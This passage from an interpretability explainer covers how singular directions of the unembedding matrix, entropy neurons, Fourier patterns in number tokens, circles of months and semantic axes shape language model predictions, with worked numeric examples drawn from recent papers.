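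When a third experiment removed a quarter of all directions after layer 12 but kept the dark band, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. Removing many directions with larger singular values therefore raises Llama 2's loss less than removing its sink. The experiments cover one family of models, and others may form sinks differently.

### Neurons that change confidence

Dark directions can also affect the output through the final normalization, which divides the whole vector by its root mean square. A component that lengthens the vector therefore shrinks what the rest of the vector contributes to each logit. If a model added a component in a direction that W_U ignores completely, and this doubled the root mean square, the logits in the toy model would all halve. The probability of "sat" would fall from 70.6% to 47.5%, but the order of the tokens would stay the same.

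Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that work this way. A neuron here is one unit of a feed-forward block, and its output weights are the vector it adds to the residual stream when active. Some neurons in the last layer have large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so these neurons are presumably useful. Researchers call them entropy neurons because they change how widely the model spreads its probability across tokens.

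In GPT-2 small, the singular values of W_U drop sharply to near zero around the 755th of 768. Stolfo and colleagues found that the output weights of the entropy neurons lie almost entirely in the dozen or so singular directions after the drop.

To separate the two ways a neuron can affect the output, they then ran the model on 25,600 tokens of web text and replaced the neuron's activation with its average, once with the normalization free to adjust and once with its scale fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing the scale made no significant difference to the change in loss. For six entropy neurons, it greatly reduced the effect, in some cases to a small fraction of its original size. This is strong causal evidence, because only the normalization's scale differed between the two runs. The researchers found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

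One entropy neuron in GPT-2 small hedges the model's predictions, slightly raising the loss when they are correct and lowering it when they are confidently wrong. Of the entropy neurons tested, it also had the strongest effect on repeated text, where the model assigns very high probability to its predicted next token. Stolfo and colleagues built sequences of 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. When they capped the neuron's activation at its first-half average, the entropy of predictions in the second half fell by up to 70%. Disabling an attention head that detects repetition made the neuron much less active.

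Other neurons regulate confidence by changing the logits directly. Stolfo and colleagues call them token frequency neurons because they raise or lower each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. One such neuron in Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens. This brings the predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, because the model on average gives common tokens more probability than their frequency justifies.

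### Small singular values can decide between likely tokens

All tokens in the vocabulary contribute to a singular value with equal weight, while most predictions depend on a few candidates. In an invented example with four tokens, the output rows are (3, 0.2) for "cup", (3, −0.2) for "glass", and (−3, 0) for both "tax" and "seven". The singular values are 6 and 0.28, but only the second direction separates "cup" from "glass". With a final vector of (1, 10), "cup" has a probability of 98%. Without the second direction, "cup" and "glass" have 50% each.

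Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested whether real models have this structure. If δ_j is the change in the logit of token j, the overall size of a change to the logits is

D = (1/V) Σ (δ_j − δ_k)²,

summed over all pairs of tokens. For small changes, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

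½ Σ p_j p_k (δ_j − δ_k)²,

where p_j is the probability of token j. The two sums differ only in their weights. Almost all of the pairs in D involve tokens that the model would never choose.

Xu folded the normalization's gains into W_U, centered it, and examined ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Xu took the part of the final vector that lies in the weakest 5% of singular directions, those with the smallest singular values, and replaced it with its average over other texts. For comparison, Xu also made changes of the same length in random directions. Averaged over 1,024 documents, the changes in the weak directions moved the logits less than the random changes did in every model, but they changed the predictions and the loss several times as much.

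The effect varied widely between documents. The dark change altered the prediction more than the random ones did in 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. In those documents, the rows of the two leading candidates tended to differ mainly along the weak directions. In general, these directions contained several times their 5% share of the squared difference between the two rows. Most of that excess also appeared between tokens sampled by how often the models predict them, so it is largely a property of common tokens.

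The result also matters for compression. Xu found that in all ten models, removing the weakest 5%, 10% or 20% of directions from W_U raised the loss more than removing the same number of random directions. Ranking the directions by their expected effect on the prediction instead mostly avoided the problem. Xu did not retrain the models after removing directions, and retraining might have repaired some of the damage.

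This finding doesn't contradict the work on entropy neurons. Xu kept the normalization's scale fixed in the main experiment, so the effects came through the logits. The near-zero directions in GPT-2 small also make up less than 2% of all directions, while Xu's band contains 5%. The dark space may therefore contain some directions that have almost no direct effect and others that are weak across the vocabulary but decisive between common words.

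It is safer to say that the space has a weak effect on the output than that it has none. *HARP* (2025), a method for detecting false statements, treats directions with a singular value of zero as a "reasoning subspace" that the unembedding matrix filters out. But when Xu removed the subspace that HARP's method selects in Llama-3.1-8B, the top token changed more often than when random components of the same length were removed.

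### Reading reliance on context

The dark space also seems to carry information at positions other than the first. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) left the first token's vector unchanged in all their experiments to avoid disturbing the attention sink.

They first gave models 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens, and swapped the dark components between sequences in four consecutive layers at a time. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the repeated half fell nearly to zero for many groups of layers. As a control, they swapped components along enough directions from the middle of the ranking to raise the loss on ordinary text by the same amount. This left copying largely intact.

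They then tested the model on questions with a passage that contradicts what it learned in training, such as those in the NQ-Swap and ConflictQA datasets. Other questions, such as those in the Cities dataset, had no passage and tested only the model's memory. This time they shuffled the components between positions within each text, in layers 20 to 23. The table gives the share of questions on which the model preferred the answer from the passage or, for Cities, the true answer.

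| Model | Dataset | No change | Middle directions shuffled | Dark directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | NQ-Swap | 88% | 81% | 22% |
| | ConflictQA | 98% | 99% | 54% |
| | Cities | 100% | 83% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | NQ-Swap | 83% | 87% | 65% |
| | ConflictQA | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| | Cities | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Qwen3-8B, the dark directions matter for using the passage but hardly at all for recalling facts. The effect in Llama is similar but much smaller. In both models, strengthening the dark component raised the share of answers taken from the passage, though only up to a point in Llama, and weakening it lowered that share.

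These findings are compatible with Cancedda's exchange experiment, in which scrambling the dark components at later positions did little harm. That experiment measured the average loss on ordinary text, where most tokens don't require exact copying from earlier in the prompt. Kuleshova and colleagues also found that most of their changes did little harm on ordinary text. They don't know how the information travels, but suggest that it may influence which positions the attention heads attend to.

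They turned the finding into a measure, the dark matter ratio. If P is the projection onto the dark space and h is the vector in some layer, the ratio is

‖P h‖ / ‖h‖.

A low ratio while the model writes an answer suggests that the model is relying less on the text it received. The DarkLens detector for answers that the source text doesn't support combines this ratio with a measure of how much the feed-forward blocks change the provisional prediction.

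The detector's AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.77 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random unsupported answer above a random supported one, so 0.5 is chance. DarkLens matched or beat most of the other methods in the comparison, but it would still make many mistakes. The dark directions appear to be specific to the task. For Llama-2-7B on one question-answering dataset, the ratio alone scored 0.72 with dark directions, 0.50 with middle directions, and 0.52 with random ones.

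### Filtering text embeddings

Search engines often represent a whole text by one vector, called a text embedding, and look for texts with similar vectors. A language model's last layer can supply such a vector without further training, but the results tend to be poor. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) noticed that multiplying these vectors by W_U gives the highest scores to common tokens such as "the" and the comma, whatever the text is about.

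To find the responsible directions, they constructed a vector whose logits approximate the logarithms of the token frequencies in a public dataset. They removed one singular direction of W_U at a time from this vector and measured how much the logits of the 100 most common tokens changed. Removing directions at either end of the ranking changed these logits the most. Their method, EmbedFilter, therefore keeps only the middle directions of each text embedding.

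The filter improved the average score on 49 standard datasets for all three models tested. With one prompt, the score for Qwen2.5-0.5B rose from 46.0 to 52.6. With the same prompt, the score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 53.5 to 56.6, even though filtering shortened its vectors from 4,096 numbers to 512. Shorter vectors take less storage and make searches faster.

A further test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a different prompt, compared ways of discarding half of the 896 dimensions.

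| What the filter removes | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.1 |
| Random coordinates | 49.3 |
| Strongest directions | 47.5 |
| Middle directions | 47.1 |
| Weakest directions | 53.2 |
| Both ends | 54.6 |

Most of the gain comes from removing the weakest directions. This fits Xu's finding that common tokens differ from one another along these directions. A model needs those differences to choose between tokens like "the" and "a" when predicting the next word, but they are little help in identifying a text's subject. The best range of directions also varies between models. Wu and colleagues moved the start of the range to direction 128 for Mistral 7B, so the range may need adjusting for a new model.

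## Numbers, months and other tokens with a natural order

Numbers, months and days of the week have a natural order, so an analyst can sort their rows and check whether the rows change regularly along the sequence. Numbers are the largest such group, since some tokenizers, including Llama 3's, have a separate token for every number from 0 to 999.

### How to search the rows for waves

The discrete Fourier transform measures how strongly the rows follow a wave of each frequency. If e(n) is the row of the number n and the sequence contains N numbers, the transform at frequency ν is

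F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn),

summed over all the numbers. Each time n increases by 1, the factor exp(−2πiνn) moves around a circle by a fraction ν of a full turn. A frequency of 1/10 therefore corresponds to a period of ten numbers. The power at a frequency is the sum of the squared sizes of F(ν) over all d coordinates, and a spike is a frequency with much more power than those next to it.

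Suppose one coordinate is 5 for even numbers and 1 for odd numbers, and the sequence runs from 0 to 7. At frequency 1/2, the factor alternates between 1 and −1. The sum is 5 − 1 + 5 − 1 + 5 − 1 + 5 − 1 = 16, and the power is 16²/8 = 32. At frequency 1/4, the factor runs through 1, −i, −1 and i, so the terms cancel and the power is 0. The only other frequency with any power is 0, which measures the average.

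If we put the even numbers first, the values become 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1. The power at frequency 1/2 drops to 0, and most of it moves to a wave with a period of 8. Because a spike depends on the order of the rows, shuffling them gives a baseline. The choice of coordinate axes doesn't affect the spike. Adding the same vector to every row changes only the power at frequency 0, so the rows don't need centering.

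Several spikes in a Fourier spectrum can come from one pattern. A pattern that depends only on a number's last digit repeats every ten numbers, and the Fourier transform splits it into waves with periods of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2.

### Circles in networks trained on modular addition

Interest in these waves grew out of work on very small networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 110 + 5 gives 2. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model first memorized these pairs and began to answer the remaining ones correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed improvement is known as grokking.

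The embedding matrix of the trained model had non-negligible power at only six frequencies. At a frequency of k/113, the model represents the number a by the pair

cos(2πka/113), sin(2πka/113),

which is a point on a circle. The layers then add numbers by adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

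To score a candidate answer c, the model computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. A single slow wave would barely distinguish that answer from its neighbours, since with k = 1 the next number would score 0.998. The model mainly uses five waves, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the next number about −2.

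Nanda and colleagues checked that the model relies on these waves by removing frequencies from its logits. Removing any of the five raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. But later parts of the model made little use of the sixth frequency in the embedding matrix, so even in this tiny network, a clear wave in W_E didn't prove that the model relied on it.

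The waves also vary between networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one-layer transformers use three to eight frequencies, and that other training settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms.

Sorting the tokens in the wrong order can hide the pattern completely. For networks trained on modular multiplication, sorting the rows by the size of the number they represent gives a spectrum with power at all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that a different order leaves power at only a few frequencies. Modulo 7, for instance, repeatedly multiplying by 3 produces the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. If we count positions from 0, then 2 is at position 2 and 6 is at position 3. Their product, 12, leaves a remainder of 5, which is at position 2 + 3 = 5. In this order, multiplying numbers means adding their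 positions, so the network can use the same kind of circle.

### Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in language models

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, applied the transform to number tokens in a wide range of models and found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in all of them, including GPT-2, GPT-OSS, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The same spikes appeared in models that aren't transformers, such as Mamba, and in GloVe and FastText, two older sets of word vectors.

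They then replaced each number's row with a single value, the frequency of that number in the training text. The spikes remained, probably because people favour round numbers, which makes multiples of 5 and 10 more common in text than the numbers around them. A model could therefore acquire the spikes just by learning how common each number is.

To test for more than frequency, Fu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict a number's remainder from its row. For division by 10, the remainder is the last digit. They scored the classifier with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance and 100 for perfect accuracy:

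κ = 100 × (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

where T is the number of possible remainders. They always tested on numbers that the classifier had not seen. This matters because their models have 1,024 dimensions, enough for a linear classifier to fit almost any labelling of 900 training rows.

Fu and colleagues ran a controlled comparison by training several models on about 10 billion tokens of the same educational web text. The transformer, with about 300 million parameters, scored 96 for even versus odd (about 98% accuracy) and 85 for the last digit (about 87%). Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, scored 95 and 78. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, stayed at chance on both tests, although its spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the raw number frequencies.

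Large pretrained models do better. In eight models from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, the scores for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were all above 98. Remainders that don't follow from the last digit are harder. For division by 7, GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B scored at chance, but DeepSeek-V3 scored 84, so its rows separate numbers by more than their last digits.

### Why a spike does not guarantee separate classes

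Fu and colleagues prove that a spike is necessary for a linear classifier to separate the remainders, but not sufficient. They group the numbers by their remainder after division by T, and add up the power at all multiples of the frequency 1/T:

Φ_T = ‖F(1/T)‖² + ‖F(2/T)‖² + … + ‖F((T−1)/T)‖².

Φ_T/N equals the variance of the groups' average rows. If Φ_T is 0, every group has the same average row and no linear classifier can separate them perfectly. The theorem's stronger claim, that no linear classifier can beat chance, holds for the logistic regression used in the tests but not for every linear rule. For example, if two even numbers are at 0 and two odd numbers are at −1 and 1, the averages are equal, but a cut at 0.5 classifies three of the four correctly.

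For the second half of the theorem, they construct rows with only one coordinate. Dividing n by T gives a quotient m and a remainder r, so that n = r + mT. The row is

e(n) = Ar + Bm.

A larger A moves the groups apart, and a larger B spreads out the numbers within each group. The power depends only on A:

Φ_T = N A² (T² − 1) / 12.

The following rows for the numbers 0 to 7 use T = 2 and A = 1, so both versions have a power of 2 at period 2.

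| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row with B = 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Row with B = 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

With B = 0.1, a cut at 0.6 separates the even numbers from the odd ones. With B = 1.5, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, so a single cut classifies at most five of the eight correctly. The advantage over chance shrinks as the sequence gets longer. For the last digits of 1,000 numbers arranged this way, the best possible accuracy is 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing.

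In this construction, the spike at frequency 1/T stays visible only while B is below about A × T. Above that limit, the frequencies next to 1/T have more power than 1/T itself. The value of 1.5 is below the limit, so the second row of the table still has a local peak at period 2.

What matters for separation is the variance between groups relative to the variance within them. In the table, this ratio is 20 for B = 0.1 and 0.09 for B = 1.5. With many coordinates, the relevant value is the largest ratio in any direction v,

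(vᵀ S_B v) / (vᵀ S_W v),

where S_B is the covariance matrix of the group averages and S_W is the covariance within groups. For the last digit, this value was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. The LSTM's periodic pattern lies along directions in which numbers with the same last digit also differ widely. A power spectrum can't reveal this, because it adds up all the directions.

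### What separates the numbers during training

To find out which information in the text separates the last digits, Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer on altered data or with restricted attention.

| Change | Score for last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most 8 numbers can interact | 77 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72 |
| At most 2 numbers can interact | 53 |
| Each number is isolated from all others | 45 |
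| Context of 2 tokens | 41 |
| Numbers come from other texts, in their original sequence | 29 |
| Each number is a random draw at the usual frequencies | Chance |

The spectrum was nearly the same in every case. The random draws in the last row preserve only how common each number is, which was enough to produce the spikes but not to separate the digits. The model learns to separate them from the words around a number and from other numbers nearby, and either source alone is enough to partly separate the digits.

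The architecture matters too. Giving the LSTM a residual stream like a transformer's raised its scores from chance to 85 for even versus odd and 39 for the last digit. The choice of optimizer had a smaller effect. Muon, a recent alternative to Adam, raised the transformer's last-digit score from 72 to 85 but lowered the score of Mamba-2, another architecture, from 80 to 77.

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition. When numbers have up to nine digits, the tokenizer splits them into groups of three digits. Each output token is then the sum of two groups and a possible carry, modulo 1,000, so the model has to learn a form of modular addition. Its rows separated the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. In models trained on sums up to 999, where each number is one token and no sum wraps around, the scores stayed near chance and the spectrum changed with the optimizer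 and the random seed. One of these models still learned to add pairs it hadn't seen, so addition doesn't require rows that separate the last digits.

The periods depend on the base in which numbers are written. A model trained on addition in base 15 separated the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, while one trained in base 16 separated no remainders. Fu and colleagues suggest that bases 10 and 15 help because each is the product of two smaller numbers with no common factor, which lets a model split the problem into two parts.

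Some evidence suggests that better-separated rows for numbers help later learning. When fine-tuned on addition, the ordinary model learned much faster than the model trained on random draws. But the random draws also kept the second model from learning anything else about numbers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rows.

### Decoding whole numbers with sine waves

In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) decoded a number's full value, rather than just a remainder, from its input row. Their accuracy was nearly perfect in several models. They designed their classifier on the assumption that the rows follow sine waves. The large model OLMo 2 32B didn't fit this pattern.

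In October 2025, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended this to the layers. If x is a vector from the model, their classifier first computes z = Wx with a learned matrix W. The score of the number r is then

Σ_j a_j sin(f_j r + φ_j) z_j,

where training adjusts the amplitude a_j, the frequency f_j and the phase φ_j of each wave. The classifier predicts the number with the highest score. Because the waves continue between the numbers it trained on, it can also predict numbers it has never seen.

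They tested it on numbers in ordinary sentences about topics such as medicine and cooking, using six models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. Accuracy on unseen numbers was above 90% in most layers. It was lowest in the first and last layers, where the information about the number is spread over many more directions.

Štefánik and colleagues also compared the input rows of eight models. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight, which was not true of a random sample of other tokens. They chose 63 because it was the largest count that gave perfect agreement, but a match that large is still very unlikely to be chance. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that the frequencies match because the models were trained on similar text, in which round numbers appear about equally often. The shared frequencies are therefore weaker evidence of a common representation of value than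 the accurate decoding of unseen numbers is.

Štefánik and colleagues tested whether a model uses the wave pattern by changing the vectors inside it. When the model was about to give a wrong answer, they mixed in a vector that their classifier decodes as the correct answer. With the best mixing strength for each layer, this fixed up to 30% of errors in multiplication and up to 42% in division. The method requires knowing the correct answer, so it can't improve a model in normal use, but it shows that later layers respond to the pattern. Kadlčík and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the embedding matrix. When they moved imprecise rows closer to the model's own wave pattern, its accuracy in arithmetic improved.

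### Tokenizers that split numbers

These methods need many single-token numbers. Gemma 2 splits every number into digits, which leaves only ten rows. Over ten rows, a wave with a period of 10 completes a single cycle, so an analyst can't tell whether it would repeat. GPT-2 has single tokens for only 819 of the numbers from 0 to 999. Because the standard transform assumes evenly spaced numbers, an analyst has to use an unbroken stretch or fit sine waves to the numbers that have their own token.

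When a number spans several tokens, the embedding matrix contains only the pieces, so the analysis has to move to the layers, which combine them. Fu and colleagues examined the middle layers of seven models at the last token of numbers up to 999,999. A linear classifier could recover the last two digits almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the remainder after division by 7.

### Months, weekdays and years

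Months form a cycle in which December is next to January. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why their vectors should form a circle. The theory concerns word2vec and similar methods, which learn from how often pairs of words occur near each other. The dot product of two word vectors approximates

log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)),

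where P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. The value is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict.

The key assumption is that this value depends only on the interval between two months, so April and June would have the same value as October and December. As a simplified example, suppose the value is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (1, 0) for winter, (0, 1) for spring, (−1, 0) for summer and (0, −1) for autumn have these dot products and lie on a circle.

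In general, a table of values that depend only on the interval around a cycle splits into sine and cosine waves. If the values fall off exponentially with distance, the amplitude of the wave with n cycles per year is approximately proportional to

√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)),

where σ sets how slowly they fall off. With σ = 1, the wave with two cycles per year has about half the amplitude of the wave with one. The slowest waves are the strongest, so a plot of the two main directions shows a circle. Years have no such wrap-around, and the theory predicts an open curve for them, with ripples from the faster waves.

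Karkada and colleagues confirmed both shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia. The curve for years has kinks around the two world wars, which many articles discuss. "May" is an exception among the months because it is also a common verb, so they left it out when computing the main directions.

The circle of months doesn't depend on texts that list the months. The months still formed a circle in the correct order after all information about which months occur together was removed, because other words also depend on the season. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August". Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the order, but adding number words was not.

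For large language models, the evidence comes from the layers of Gemma 2 2B, where Karkada and colleagues found a similar circle using prompts such as "The month of the year is May". "May" was in its proper place here because the context shows that it means the month. The theory also predicts a circle in the rows of W_E, but this experiment doesn't test that prediction, because attention had already combined information from the whole prompt.

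Štefánik and colleagues applied their sine-wave classifier to weekdays and months, training it on all but one item and predicting the one left out. In each of six models, it identified 6 of the 7 days and 11 of the 12 months. It always missed the first item in the list, even when they reversed the order, so they attribute the error to the classifier rather than the models. Because there are so few items, repeating the test with the months in random orders would be a fair check.

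### How the statistics of answers order the rows

Co-occurrence explains circles in older word vectors, but a language model learns by predicting a next token. Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, derive the resulting patterns from the gradients. In their experiments, a small network receives a number from 101 to 140 and two numbers from 11 to 20, and has to predict the sum. For a network without nonlinear steps, the main part of the early update to the input row of token a is proportional to

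Σ_y P(y | a) u_y,

where P(y | a) is the probability of the answer y when a is in the input, and u_y is the output row of y. Tokens with similar answers therefore get similar updates. Leaving aside the second small number, adding 11 gives the answers 112 to 151 and adding 12 gives 113 to 152, so the two ranges share 39 of their 40 answers. Adding 20 shares only 31 answers with adding 11. The rows of 11 to 20 accordingly line up in numerical order.

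Yao and Xu tested this by choosing the inputs so that every small number had the same distribution of answers. The rows still became ordered, but more slowly. The numbers now differed only in which other numbers they occurred with in the input, and this difference affects the gradient through a term that is small early in training.

Similarly, each answer's output row moves towards the input rows of the tokens that lead to it. In modular addition, the smallest and largest answers come from similar inputs, so the output rows form a ring. The ring appeared even in the linear network, which can't learn modular addition. A ring in W_U therefore doesn't prove that the model can solve the task, since it may reflect only the task's statistics.

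According to the theory, for ordinary text, input rows should be similar if the same tokens tend to follow them, and output rows if the same tokens tend to precede them. Yao and Xu trained small versions of Qwen2.5 on parts of the Pile and found this relationship in both matrices, most clearly for pairs of very similar rows. They also compared the statistics with the tied matrix of the pretrained Qwen2.5-3B and found the digits 0 to 9 in numerical order in both. They caution that the estimate may fail for other models, because it depends on the random starting values and on training data that developers often don't publish.

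### Even and odd numbers in two dimensions

Numbers can also form groups that have little to do with arithmetic. Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, trained a transformer whose vectors have only two coordinates, so a plot shows them exactly. Its vocabulary is the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign. After a plus sign, the model should output the most recent even number instead of a sum, so the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 + should continue with 6.

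After training, the six even numbers were spread out at the top of the plane, the five odd numbers were bunched together in the centre, and the plus sign was far from both. This is because the task requires the model to tell the even numbers apart to output the right one, but never to distinguish one odd number from another.

Because the model is small, Mahajne and Moldwin could follow the groups through the rest of the computation. At a plus sign, the attention head scores even numbers higher than odd ones and recent numbers higher than earlier ones. It then adds a vector that moves the plus sign's position in the plane into the region where the model predicts the selected number. The model therefore uses the separation in the embedding matrix to solve the task, although the analysis covers only one training run. A Fourier transform of the rows for 0 to 9 would show power at period 2, even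 though the model never adds numbers together.

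## Directions that track word meaning

Unlike numbers and months, most words have no natural order, but an analyst can create one by choosing two opposites, such as "kind" and "cruel", and measuring where other words fall between them. Psychologists began doing this in the 1950s using people's ratings. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) describes how Charles Osgood and associates had people rate words on scales such as cold to warm and small to big, then extracted the main components of the ratings.

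### Scoring words on a semantic axis

A semantic axis is a direction that runs from one meaning to its opposite. If p_j and n_j are the rows of the positive and negative word in pair j, the axis for N pairs is

a = (1/N) Σ_j (p_j − n_j) / ‖p_j − n_j‖.

Dividing by the length gives every pair the same weight. A word's score is the cosine similarity of its row and the axis.

In an invented example, the rows are (2, 2) for "kind", (−1, −2) for "cruel", (2, 1) for "gentle" and (−2, −2) for "brutal". Subtracting "cruel" from "kind" gives (3, 4), and subtracting "brutal" from "gentle" gives (4, 3). Dividing each difference by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the axis is their average, (0.7, 0.7). On this axis, "nurse" at (1, 3) scores 0.89, "thief" at (−2, 1) scores −0.32, and "table" at (1, −1) scores 0.

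One pair of words is rarely enough to isolate a direction for one meaning, because the two words can differ in several ways. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha and colleagues point out that "king" and "queen" could stand for male and female, for words with k and words with q, or for neighbouring cards in a deck. Averaging the differences from several pairs keeps what they have in common and weakens the rest.

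Centering doesn't change the axis, because the average row cancels in each difference, but it does change the scores.

### Comparison with human ratings

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, compared such scores with a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. They compared 301 words on 28 scales, with an average of 24 ratings per word on each scale. They built each axis from ten pairs of opposites. They worked mainly with the chat versions of Gemma 3 with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, whose embedding and unembedding matrices are tied.

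The correlation between the scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the scales. If both were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.3 would mean that the scores order two random words the same way people do about 60% of the time, and 0.7 would mean about 75%. The results for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models were similar but somewhat weaker.

Whitening the rows, the step behind the causal inner product, lowered the average correlation by about 20%. Kozlowski and colleagues argue that this happens because whitening removes overlaps between axes, and those overlaps are part of how people judge words. Whitening may also have lowered the correlation by magnifying noise.

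People's ratings on different scales are correlated. For example, they tend to rate soft things as kind and strong things as big. Kozlowski and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of scales correlates across words, both in the survey and in Gemma 3 12B. The two sets of correlations agreed closely (correlation 0.82). The angles between the model's axes also matched the survey (correlation 0.76), although most axes were far from parallel. Many pairs had cosine similarities below 0.05, and many others were between 0.1 and 0.3.

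Because the axes overlap, a few components can summarize them. The three strongest components account for 40% to 55% of the variation in the 28 scores. If the scores for the 301 words were unrelated, the top three would account for about 17% by chance. Researchers in Osgood's tradition call the three components in human ratings evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Gemma's strongest component is also evaluation. Its second separates "plain" and "base" from "spicy" and "fiery", which is closer to vividness than to potency. Its third roughly matches activity, with "rapid" and "danger" at one end and "calm" and "slow" at the other.

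### Moving a word along an axis

When two axes overlap, moving a word along one also changes its score on the other. Suppose the soft–hard axis in the example above is (1, 0). Its cosine similarity with the kind–cruel axis is 0.71, so a step of length 1 towards "kind" moves a word 0.71 towards "soft". This follows from the geometry alone, and the model's layers might not use the overlap.

Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether these directions affect a model's answers by editing one word's row at a time. They added an axis scaled to 35% of the row's length, then restored the row to its original length. If the row starts out perpendicular to the axis, this rotates it by about 19 degrees. They then asked the model which of two opposites it associates more with the word, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. In their illustration, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" makes the model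 more likely to call winter kind.

The side effect on another scale grew with the cosine similarity between the two axes. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. The larger models showed the same pattern with smaller effects. A general disturbance from editing the row would not depend on this similarity, so the result is good evidence that the layers respond to a word's position along these axes.

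The model uses the same matrix for input and output, but the edit must work through the input, because changing the output row of "winter" can't affect the choice between "kind" and "cruel".

### Categories and subcategories

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) look for one vector per category, because a category like "animal" has no natural opposite and so can't be defined by pairs of opposites. They use the centered and whitened output rows of Gemma 2B and Llama 3, and take their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, with "dog" under "mammal" and "mammal" under "animal".

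In their theory, adding an "animal" vector to the final vector should make animal words more likely without favouring dogs over cats. The addition changes each token's logit by the dot product of the token's unembedding row and the "animal" vector, so all animal words need the same dot product with it.

Park and colleagues derive from requirements of this kind that the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a part perpendicular to it. If "animal" is (2, 0), "mammal" could be (2, 1) and "bird" (2, −1). Subtracting "animal" leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are perpendicular to (2, 0). The vectors for several subcategories form the corners of a shape, such as a triangle for "mammal", "bird" and "fish".

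To test this on more than 900 WordNet categories, they estimated each vector from 70% of a category's words. The remaining words projected onto the vector about as far as the theory predicts, and random words projected close to zero. When they shuffled the rows among the tokens, the remaining words also projected close to zero, so the directions depend on which words the rows belong to.

They also added the direction from one category to another and measured how the logit differences between words changed. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over all pairs of words.

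| Direction added | Change along that direction | Change between subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile: −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food: 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player: −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 makes an animal word about 170 times as probable relative to a plant word. The average change between mammals and reptiles is close to zero, but the standard deviation is 1.22, so the relative probability of two particular words often changes by a factor of three.

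These numbers are computed from the matrix alone, because the change in a logit difference is the same for every text. They don't show that the layers ever move the final vector this way.

### Would random vectors look the same?

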